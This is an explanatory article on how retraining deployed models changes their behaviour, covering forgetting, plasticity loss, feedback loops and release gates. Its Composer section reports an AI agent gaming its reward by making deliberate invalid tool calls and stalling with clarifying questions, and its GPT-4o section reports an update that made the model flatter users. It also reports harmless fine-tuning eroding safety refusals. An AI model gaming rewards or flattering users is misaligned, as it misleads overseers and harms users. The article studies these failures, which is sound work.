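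The rollbacks were disappointing even on a stream with subtle corruption, made specifically to show their value. The system did roll back, but it still made far fewer correct predictions than the methods that simply retrained. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed the trial period, and rollback with it, the score rose on 11 of the 13 streams. This score counted each retraining as one wrong prediction. The trial had been rejecting many new models that would have helped.

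## What does an update do to what the model already knew?

A retrained model can be more accurate overall than the one it replaces and still do worse on some cases the old one handled well. This happens because a model uses the same weights for every input. In a model that scores invoices, for example, a change that corrects one invoice's score also shifts the scores of others. Designers can calculate the size of that shift for a single small training step.

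### One training step and its side effects

Imagine a toy version of the invoice model that looks at only two things: whether the total is round (x₁) and whether the supplier is new (x₂), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its output is a number of suspicion points,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights are currently 1. An invoice with both features, written (1,1), therefore gets 2 points. Now an inspector decides that an invoice with a round total from an established supplier, (1,0), deserved 2 points, though the model gave it only 1. The team trains the model on this one case with a step size of 0.5.

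Take half the squared error as the loss, L = ½(f(x) − y)². Its gradient is the error, f(x) − y, times the gradient of the output, ∇f(x), which lists how strongly the output on x responds to each weight. One training step then changes the weights by

θ_new − θ_old = −η (f(x) − y) ∇f(x)

The output on some other case, x′, shifts by roughly this weight change multiplied by its own gradient, ∇f(x′). Putting the two together gives

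change in f(x′) ≈ −η × [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)] × (f(x) − y)

The shift is minus the step size, times the overlap of the two gradients, times the error signal. The overlap is the sum of the two gradients' entry-by-entry products. It is large when the same weights matter to both cases, and zero when the two cases depend on different weights.

In the toy model, the gradient of the output is the invoice's pair of numbers, and the error signal is 1 − 2 = −1. The update raises the output for the training invoice from 1 to 1.5. For (1,1), the overlap is 1, so the output also rises by 0.5, from 2 to 2.5, even though that invoice was not in the training data. For (0,1), an uneven total from a new supplier, the overlap is 0 and the output stays at 1.

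Training is only useful because of side effects like this. If a step on one invoice changed no other score, it could never improve the model's handling of an invoice it hadn't seen. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) derives a version of the formula for classifiers, with an extra factor because their probabilities must add up to one, and demonstrates it on handwritten digits. A single step on an image of a 4 clearly changed the model's predictions for a 9, which looks similar, raising the probability it gave to "4". The same step hardly changed its predictions for a 0.

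The formula is exact for the toy model because its gradients don't depend on its weights. A neural network's gradients do, so the formula leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the step size. Ren argues that this remainder is negligible for one small step but can matter over a long run. The overlap also changes during training. In the digit experiments its size changed a lot, though the ranking of which digits a step on a 4 affects most stayed fairly stable after a messy start. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most large networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which carry momentum over from earlier steps, so the effect of an example depends partly on the examples before it.

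The formula is harder to apply to language models because their output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which depends on the ones before. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this problem by applying the formula only to the first token of an answer. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) analyse how influence builds up among whole answers, and use this to propose why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. They also study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If this training runs for too long, even the preferred answers become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect" and attribute it to the steps that make rejected answers less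 likely. Explanations like these came after others had observed the behaviour, and explaining a known behaviour is easier than predicting it.

### Forgetting and its remedies

Suppose the correct score for (1,1) invoices is 2 points, as the toy model scored them before the update. If this month's training data contain no such invoice, no error signal will push the score back down from 2.5, and next month's steps may push it further up. Forgetting is the build-up of such uncorrected shifts on cases that are no longer in the training data.

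An update can severely damage a model's existing skills. *HINT-WAM* (2026) started from robot-control models that succeeded in 96.55 per cent of attempts at their original tasks, and trained them only on a new set of tasks. Success on the old tasks fell below 45 per cent with every training method in the study. The lowest figure, 32.85 per cent, came from a method that updated more of the model, which helped on the new tasks but meant that more of the old skills were lost.

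The damage is sometimes hard to see in the output. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model in stages to turn written instructions into settings for a controller that manages computing resources. The damage looked like small changes in the model's text, such as a missing clause, and only running the controller revealed how much they mattered. After the last stage, on one of two task sequences, the model did no better than a simple program that copied the answer to the most similar training example. The invoice team faces the same risk if it checks whether an agent's reports are well worded but not which payments they hold up.

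How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on when it is tested. In an experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) found that retention dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered. A team that tests a candidate partway through training may therefore reject it because of forgetting that would have shrunk by the end.

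The most direct remedy is replay, mixing old cases into the new training data so that a wrong shift on an old case produces an error signal. If the toy model alternates between training on (1,0) and (1,1), its weights settle at 2 and 0, and both invoices get the correct score of 2 points. But (0,1), which was not replayed, falls from 1 point to 0. Replay protects only the cases it includes and others that depend on the weights in the same way, so a forecast of which cases the model is about to forget would help in choosing what to replay.

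Replay works well in practice. It brought the best robot model in *HINT-WAM* within 1.5 per cent of its original success rate on the old tasks. In the resource-management study, it brought performance close to that of a model trained on all the stages at once. That study tried no other remedy and only one model, so it doesn't show how replay compares with the alternatives. Chen and colleagues rate replay's storage requirements as high and its training requirements as medium, with no delay when the model is in use. The larger obstacle may be legal, because a company that must delete a supplier's records after some years can't replay them afterwards.

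Elastic weight consolidation protects weights instead of cases, so it needs no old records during the update. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). When a model that has learned task A trains on task B, the method adds a penalty to the loss, which *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes as

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

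Here L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on task A, Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value. The spring is stiffer for weights with a larger Fᵢ.

*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines Fᵢ as the squared derivative of the log probability of each answer with respect to weight i, averaged over the old data. A high value means that the model's old answers are sensitive to that weight. With λ set to 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 4, but only about 0.001 if its importance is 0.01. The model can therefore learn by changing the weights that the old task hardly uses. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that 200 examples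 were enough to estimate Fᵢ on a standard image dataset. The team has to store two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance.

The penalty's weakness is that it treats each weight separately. Suppose the toy model's old task was (1,1), to which both weights matter equally, and give each an importance of 1. With λ at 1, training on (1,0) until the weights settle leaves them at 1.5 and 1. The new invoice then gets 1.5 points and the old one 2.5, so both are half a point off, even though weights of 2 and 0 would suit both. The penalty can't represent that one weight can safely rise if the other falls. It is also unclear whether the penalty suits long sequences of updates, such as the dozen that a model updated monthly would go through in its first year. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original paper derived the penalty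 only for two tasks, and that a later critic doubted whether it suits more.

The remaining option is to freeze the old weights and give new material weights of its own. The invoice team could add a module for the foreign branch and leave everything else unchanged. As long as domestic invoices pass only through the old weights, their scores can't change. According to Chen and colleagues, such modules take little compute to train, but they take up more storage as they accumulate, slow the model slightly, and make it harder for one task to benefit from training on another. The system also needs a way to choose the module for each invoice. Later updates must also leave each module's weights alone. In the resource-management study, the team tuned the same small adapter at every stage, and it forgot earlier material.

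### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains for long enough can also lose its ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this on a long sequence of small tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell apart a different pair of object types, such as cats and houses. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a drop in accuracy on new tasks meant the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

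In a second experiment, a network learned image classes five at a time, up to 100, while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After about 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Since the old classes stayed in the training data, forgetting can't explain the gap. A simulated walking robot did worst. Although its surroundings never changed, it improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

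Dohare and colleagues found that many units in these networks had gone dormant and that the rest had become less varied. This fits the side-effect formula. When x′ equals x, the formula gives the effect of a step on the trained case, and the overlap is the squared length of that case's gradient. A dormant unit adds almost nothing to the gradient, so a step taken on the same error changes the output less.

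Several standard techniques, including Adam, made the problem worse. Keeping the weights small helped in many cases. Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, worked best. It resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step, and it maintained plasticity for as long as they ran it. But the resets are one more source of random change that designers have to account for.

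These networks were small. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tests for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the sequence. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

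All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones did so later. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters didn't decline until after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. The largest first got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5 per cent, and then got worse. Doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before the decline began. The decline also appeared when the languages were mixed throughout, so it doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found several symptoms of the decline but no single cause.

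A company that fine-tunes a large model on a few hundred verdicts a month uses far less data than 280 billion tokens. The risk is more serious for a small network that learns online for years. Its owners could use the Vietnamese test by training a copy every few months on a fixed task that the model has never seen, and checking whether it takes longer than last time. If it does, they could start again from random weights, which restores plasticity but erases everything the model knew. In *FIRE* (2026), which tested partial resets on a small GPT model, a full reset left the model no better than one that had already lost some plasticity.

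### Safety training can wear off

Refusing harmful requests is also learned behaviour, and it depends on the same weights as everything else. In 2024 Qi and colleagues showed that as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken it, as Bach, Nguyen and colleagues recount in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). Later studies confirmed the effect of harmless data. (Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples spreads to unrelated behaviour, is a separate problem.)

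Bach and colleagues then asked which harmless examples weaken a model's safety training. They took Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and measured the length of the loss gradient that each example produced in a safety-trained model. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples, choosing either those with the longest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median length, or a random sample. The table shows how often harmful requests from a standard test succeeded afterwards.

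| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, such as classification tasks. A safety-trained model tends to reply to these at length, so a one-word answer produces a large error even when the content is harmless. The side-effect formula suggests why gradient size matters. To a first approximation, a step on one example can shift the output on any other case by at most the step size times the product of the two gradients' lengths. Training on examples with short gradients therefore limits the side effects on all other cases, including refusals.

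Gradient length isn't the whole explanation. Bach and colleagues found that capping long gradients during training, a common precaution, did not protect the models enough. They suspect that examples with long gradients pull a model back towards its state before safety training. The evidence is suggestive. After training on the examples with the longest gradients, the models' outputs were closer to those of the original pretrained models. But the gradients matched the supposed direction back to that state only weakly, and in different parts of the two models.

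Leaving out the large gradients reduces the loss of safety but doesn't prevent it. The attack success rate on Qwen still rose from 2.1 to 5.8 per cent. Choosing the smallest gradients protected safety better but lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the tasks the models were meant to learn. The median rule still helped after four tasks in a row, when attacks on a smaller Qwen model succeeded 6.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.8 per cent with random selection and 16.6 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. The rule also doesn't need a collection of safety examples to replay.

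A team may also get little warning before an update makes a model unsafe. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier work that found a "safety basin" around a safety-trained model's weights, where refusals hold up under small changes in the weights but collapse abruptly beyond a certain point. Several updates could therefore pass a safety test while moving the model closer to that point. Bach and colleagues estimate the remaining margin by shifting the weights in 100 random directions and measuring how far safety holds. By this measure, fine-tuning Qwen on random examples left it with 73 per cent of its original margin.

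### Why a better model can break a workflow

An update that improves average accuracy can still cause trouble for people and software that rely on the old model. Suppose the current invoice model is right on 900 of 1,000 test invoices and a candidate replacement is right on 920.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 870 | 30 |
| Current model wrong | 50 | 50 |

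The candidate fixes 50 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones. Inspectors were probably familiar with the old mistakes. They knew that the model misjudged freight bills, for example, and checked those by hand. Nobody is watching for the 30 new ones, so each may do more harm than an old mistake did.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example close to the invoice model. A finance department uses text-recognition software to read receipts and keeps a blacklist of fake company names such as "G00gle llc.", spelled with zeros. Engineers retrain the software on a larger and messier set of handwriting, and its overall accuracy improves, but it now tends to read zeros as the letter o. The system as a whole gets worse, even though the blacklist hasn't changed, because the software reads the fake name as "Google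 llc.", which isn't on the blacklist, and the fraud goes through.

An update is backward compatible to the extent that it avoids errors on cases the old model got right. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with two scores. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right, here 870 out of 900, or 96.7 per cent. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's mistakes that the old model also made, here 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent. Error compatibility is useful when both models are very accurate, because trust compatibility will then be high even if nearly every remaining mistake is new.

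Some incompatibility appears without any new data. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on the same 6,000 cases, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Over 25 such pairs, both models averaged 70.5 per cent accuracy, but the second got 5.5 per cent of the first one's correct answers wrong, and more than a fifth of its mistakes were new. When they added noisy examples to the training data, compatibility often fell significantly even as accuracy rose. The new errors tended to appear where the noise was concentrated, so a team that adds cheap labels for one type of invoice should check that type first for new errors.

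*ContinualDrive* (2026) found the same thing in a harder setting. It updated driving planners, models that choose a car's path, on one group of traffic scenarios after another. In 576 before-and-after comparisons on old scenarios, 116 passes became failures and 117 failures became passes, so the overall pass rate barely moved even though 40 per cent of the results changed. Chance explains part of this, since planners that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. A team that wants to know how much disruption an update caused should therefore first train the same model twice on the same data and count how often the two disagree.

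Measured forgetting also depends on which scores are compared. The usual measure compares a model's final score on a group of scenarios with its score just after it learned that group. By this measure, the planners showed no detectable forgetting in simulated driving. But they drove worse than the original planner, and almost all of the decline had happened by the time they finished learning each group, too early for the usual measure to capture. In the main experiment, much of the damage came from the first update. A release gate that compares each candidate only with the version it replaces can similarly pass a long series of small losses. Comparing each candidate with the original model as well would expose them.

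## What happens when a model influences the data it learns from?

A deployed model often influences the data it later learns from, because people use its scores to choose which cases to check and because people change their behaviour in response to its decisions. This is called a feedback loop. In the updates described so far, the new data would have been much the same whichever model was running. When there is a feedback loop, a team that wants to predict how the model will change also has to predict how people will react to it.

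### Fraud that nobody looks for

The invoice team gets verdicts only where the model already predicted a problem. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have long studied a version of it as verification bias. If only the patients doctors select get a definitive test, estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be wrong.

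Suppose the top 400 invoices come mostly from new suppliers and 20 per cent of them turn out bad, so the inspectors find 80 bad invoices a month. Inspectors once checked 1,000 freight invoices and found only 20 bad, so the model scores freight at 0.02. Then hauliers start to overcharge on 30 per cent of the 2,000 freight invoices that arrive each month. The company now overpays on 600 invoices a month, but none of these errors appear in its training data because no freight invoice reaches the top 400.

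Retraining doesn't correct the error. If the team trains only on inspected invoices, the freight score stays at 0.02 because no new freight verdicts arrive. If the team counts every uninspected invoice as legitimate, the score falls further. This option is tempting because it adds 39,600 labels a month without any inspections. But after one month the records contain 20 bad freight invoices in 3,000, and after a year 20 in 25,000, which gives a score of 0.0008. A release gate wouldn't catch the error, because its test invoices come from the same inspections.

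Now suppose the team spends 40 of its 400 monthly inspections on invoices drawn at random from the whole workload. About two a month will be freight, so after five months the inspectors will have checked ten and found about three bad. Each of the ten had a 1-in-1,000 chance of inspection, so the team has to count it as 1,000 invoices, making 10,000 in all. Without this weighting, the freight estimate would rise only to 23 bad in 1,010, or 2.3 per cent. With it, the estimate rises to about 27 per cent, freight moves to the top of the list, and the inspectors start finding 30 bad invoices in every 100 instead of 20. Until then, the company finds about seven fewer bad invoices a month, because 40 random invoices contain about one bad one and 40 high-scoring invoices contain eight.

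*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates this problem for insurance claims. Each claim had two characteristics between 0 and 1, and both raised the chance of fraud with a true weight of 1. The model initially estimated these weights as 2 and 1. The usual rule is to investigate the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud, and under this rule the model always picked a claim with both characteristics at their maximum. Such claims reveal only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the investigation results as well as the true weights do. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the estimates settled around wrong values.

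Revelas and colleagues propose instead choosing claims to investigate at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. Investigators still spend most of their time on high-scoring claims, but they also check some of the others. In the simulation, this rule recovered the true weights. The evidence is limited to simulations, and the general condition under which a rule lets a model learn the truth remains a conjecture. Testing the rule on real data would be hard because a fair test needs randomly investigated claims, which insurers rarely have.

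Revelas and colleagues also prove that the model needs no special correction for selection if the pattern of fraud never changes and the choice of claims to inspect depends only on recorded information. Human judgement easily breaks the second condition, for example when an invoice inspector acts on an unrecorded phone tip. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studies models that predict acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, where doctors decide whom to test partly on clinical information that the models never receive.

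In payment fraud, by contrast, the labels are missing for high-scoring payments, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains. The payment company blocks these payments and never finds out which were legitimate, while those it lets through eventually prove fraudulent or not. A legitimate payment that the model blocked may therefore be labelled as fraud in the next training set. To get the missing labels, the company can let through a random control group of payments, whatever their scores. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls this a simple form of exploration and also describes rules that favour payments where the expected loss is small or the model is uncertain. Such rules matter more here than for invoices, because the company loses money on each fraud it lets through, whereas checking an extra invoice only takes an inspector's time.

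### Predictions that change what they predict

Selective labels record only some outcomes, but a deployed model can also change the outcomes themselves. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model predicts default, default becomes more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard mathematical framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted.

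In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself, according to *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. If both range from 0 to 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast is then an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. That line must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, at some point.

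Perdomo and colleagues extend this reasoning to models with many weights. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when a model with weights θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

θ_next = the weights with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_now)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

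ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data shift when the weights move by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and a sharper curve makes the minimum harder to move. The smoothness, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the gradient. Each retraining shrinks the remaining distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

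A single number is enough to see the rule at work. Suppose the invoice model estimates how many of every 1,000 invoices from new suppliers are irregular. Ten are irregular whatever the model does. When the company expects trouble it pays late, and some suppliers respond by adding unauthorised fees. Each irregular invoice that the model predicts thus creates s more. The team retrains on the results, so

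next estimate = 10 + s × last estimate

With s = 0.5 and a first estimate of 0, the next estimates are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they converge to 20. They would also fall to 20 from a first estimate of 40. With s = 1.2 and a first estimate of 0, the next estimates are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep rising until something outside the formula stops them. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1 and ε equals s, so the general condition becomes s < 1.

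A team that knows s can therefore predict the whole trajectory. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to calculate s from three successive versions of the model. In the runaway case, the estimates rise by 10 and then by 12, so s is 12/10, or 1.2. The team could calculate this after two retrainings, long before the estimates become absurd. But the result is reliable only if nothing else changes, since ordinary drift would also alter the ratio.

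A stable point can still be a bad outcome. At the stable point of 20, the model predicts 20 irregular invoices and inspectors find 20, although half of them exist only because of the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model even if a different model would do better.

Perdomo and colleagues also point out that a model can achieve a low loss by steering, which means pushing outcomes towards whatever is easier to predict. They give the example of a biased coin that becomes more likely to land on the predicted side as the prediction becomes more confident. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 75 per cent, and the coin lands on the predicted side 75 per cent of the time. A model that predicts 83 per cent raises the true rate to only 77 per cent, so it is overconfident. Its average squared error is still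 lower, because the coin has become more predictable.

### Where the guarantee fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that each of their conditions is necessary by constructing a case in which retraining fails to converge without it. Real systems often violate several of these conditions. Neural networks don't have the single-valley loss that strong convexity requires, the model's influence on the data is often strong, and people's responses can jump when a score crosses a threshold.

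Suppose the company warns every supplier with a score of at least 0.5, and suppliers cheat unless warned. A supplier with a score of 1 therefore bills honestly, so retraining lowers its score to 0. The supplier then cheats, and the next retraining raises the score back to 1. The model alternates forever, and no stable point exists. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". For example, doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, and the treatment makes the chance of illness change abruptly at that threshold.

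The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But suppliers remember how the company treated them last year, so rolling back to an old version of the invoice model wouldn't bring back the old invoices.

One way around these problems is to accept a mixture of models, in which the system picks one of several models at random for each case, instead of seeking a single stable model. The mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. In the warning example, half the scores could be 0.5 and the other half just below it. The supplier then cheats half the time, and no fixed score fits the combined records better. Full retraining jumps between 0 and 1 and misses this mixture, but small online updates end up hovering around 0.5. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a guarantee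 of this kind for online algorithms without assuming anything about how people respond. It also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of models that a team has to deploy. Their method requires a convex loss and needs about d × log(1/tolerance) deployments, where d is the number of weights. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when the tolerance is small. For a model with 20 weights and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 92 deployments before the constants it leaves out, which would take nearly eight years at one deployment a month. A mixture would also be hard to defend to an auditor, because two identical invoices could get different scores.

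Hardt takes another approach, which works even when the model's influence is strong. He adds a penalty, δ, on large predictions. In the single-number example, this changes the rule to

next estimate = (10 + s × last estimate) / (1 + δ)

With s = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, each retraining now shrinks the distance to the stable point by a fifth, and the estimates settle at about 33 instead of diverging. But when the model predicts 33 irregular invoices, about 50 occur. Hardt's point is that the model can still rank suppliers correctly even if its estimates are wrong. If the feedback is equally strong for every supplier, the model still ranks them by the irregularities they would have had anyway, and the company needs only that ranking to choose 400 invoices.

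The ranking can be wrong when feedback is stronger for some suppliers than for others. Hardt's equations also cover this case. Suppose one group would have 10 irregular invoices per 1,000 without feedback and has s = 1.2, while another would have 12 and has s = 0.5. With the same penalty, the estimates settle at 33 and 12. The group with the lower underlying rate gets an estimate almost three times as high, only because it reacts more strongly to late payment. Hardt's results are mathematical and include no experiments on deployed systems, so teams would have to measure how unequal the feedback is in their own case.

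### Training on a model's own outputs

Models that generate text or images can be trained on their own output, because it ends up in later training sets. This may cause model collapse, in which each new generation loses more of the variety in the original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when too little fresh real data is added, and that it is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. The review lists three sources of error that build up over generations: finite samples, models' inability to represent every pattern, and imperfect training.

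Finite samples alone can produce the effect. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's output is in Norwegian and its successor trains on 100 samples of that output. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the samples are in Norwegian. In that case, the successor never learns to produce any, and neither do the models trained on its output.

But developers rarely throw away their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original real data instead of replacing them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the disagreement that followed. Some studies confirm that the error levels off, but others find that collapse persists even in mixed data, or that accumulation only delays it. Developers may therefore need fresh real data in every round of training.

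Hardt's mathematics clarifies what fresh data do. If a fixed share of each training set is synthetic and the rest is fresh real data, then

gap to the real data after training = synthetic share × gap before

With 80 per cent synthetic data, only about 11 per cent of the original gap remains after ten rounds. With 100 per cent, the gap stays the same rather than growing, because the equation assumes unlimited samples and perfect training, which excludes the errors that cause collapse. If developers keep all earlier data and add a fixed amount of real and synthetic data each round, the gap still closes, but more and more slowly.

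Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes at least four related phenomena, including errors that grow without limit and outputs that narrow to a few types. The invoice team has a similar problem when it counts low-scoring invoices as legitimate, because those labels are the model's own output. Its random inspections are equivalent to fresh real data.

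### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Feedback loops run much faster when users' reactions serve as the reward signal, the score that training tries to raise. The company behind the code editor Cursor first did this with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

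0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 25 per cent, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion below that level.

The method requires data from the current model, so after each update the company has to give the new version to users before it can calculate the next one. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was that programmers saw fewer unwanted ones.

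In March 2026 the company described a similar system for Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. The team wanted to train on real users because the person directing the agent is harder to simulate than the computer, which is fairly easy.

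Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. The system turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs the new version through tests that include the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regressions, the company deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can use several versions of the model in a day.

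In an A/B test, which gave some users the new version of Composer and others the old one, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many updates these gains took. The results suggest that the loop can improve a product, but they provide little evidence about how predictable any single update is.

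Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward during training without doing better work. One exploited the team's practice of discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20 per cent. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The flaw resembles selective labels, since failures were missing from the training data, but here the model had learned to cause the omissions.

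In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to recognise because a good agent should ask when a request is unclear. But nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

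Jackson and colleagues accept that such exploits, known as reward hacking, are a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, but argue that they are also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score. Real users want their work done and react badly if it isn't, so their reactions to each exploit help developers find the flaw that allowed it.

As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, that argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. In both exploits it didn't. Staff spotted the clarifying questions on a chart of editing rates and rewrote the reward; users' annoyance didn't correct the problem. Users also can't object to faults they don't notice, such as a security hole that comes to light months later. The Composer case is better evidence for close monitoring by staff than for relying on users to expose cheating. Nobody had predicted either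 exploit, but the team was watching the system closely and could correct both.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the update passed the company's checks.

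The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

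A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. In an invented example, the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 3 points. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for users' ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.8 to 0.6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 to 0.7. Starting from the first weights, a change that moves 0.04 of the weight to users' ratings would leave the honest answer ahead, but two such changes together would put the flattering answer ahead. Testing each change separately can therefore miss their combined effect.

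Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it despite these concerns because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

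The A/B test could hardly have been an independent check, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. A release gate can detect this kind of error only if some of its evidence comes from a source that the training didn't use, as the expert testers' impressions did here.

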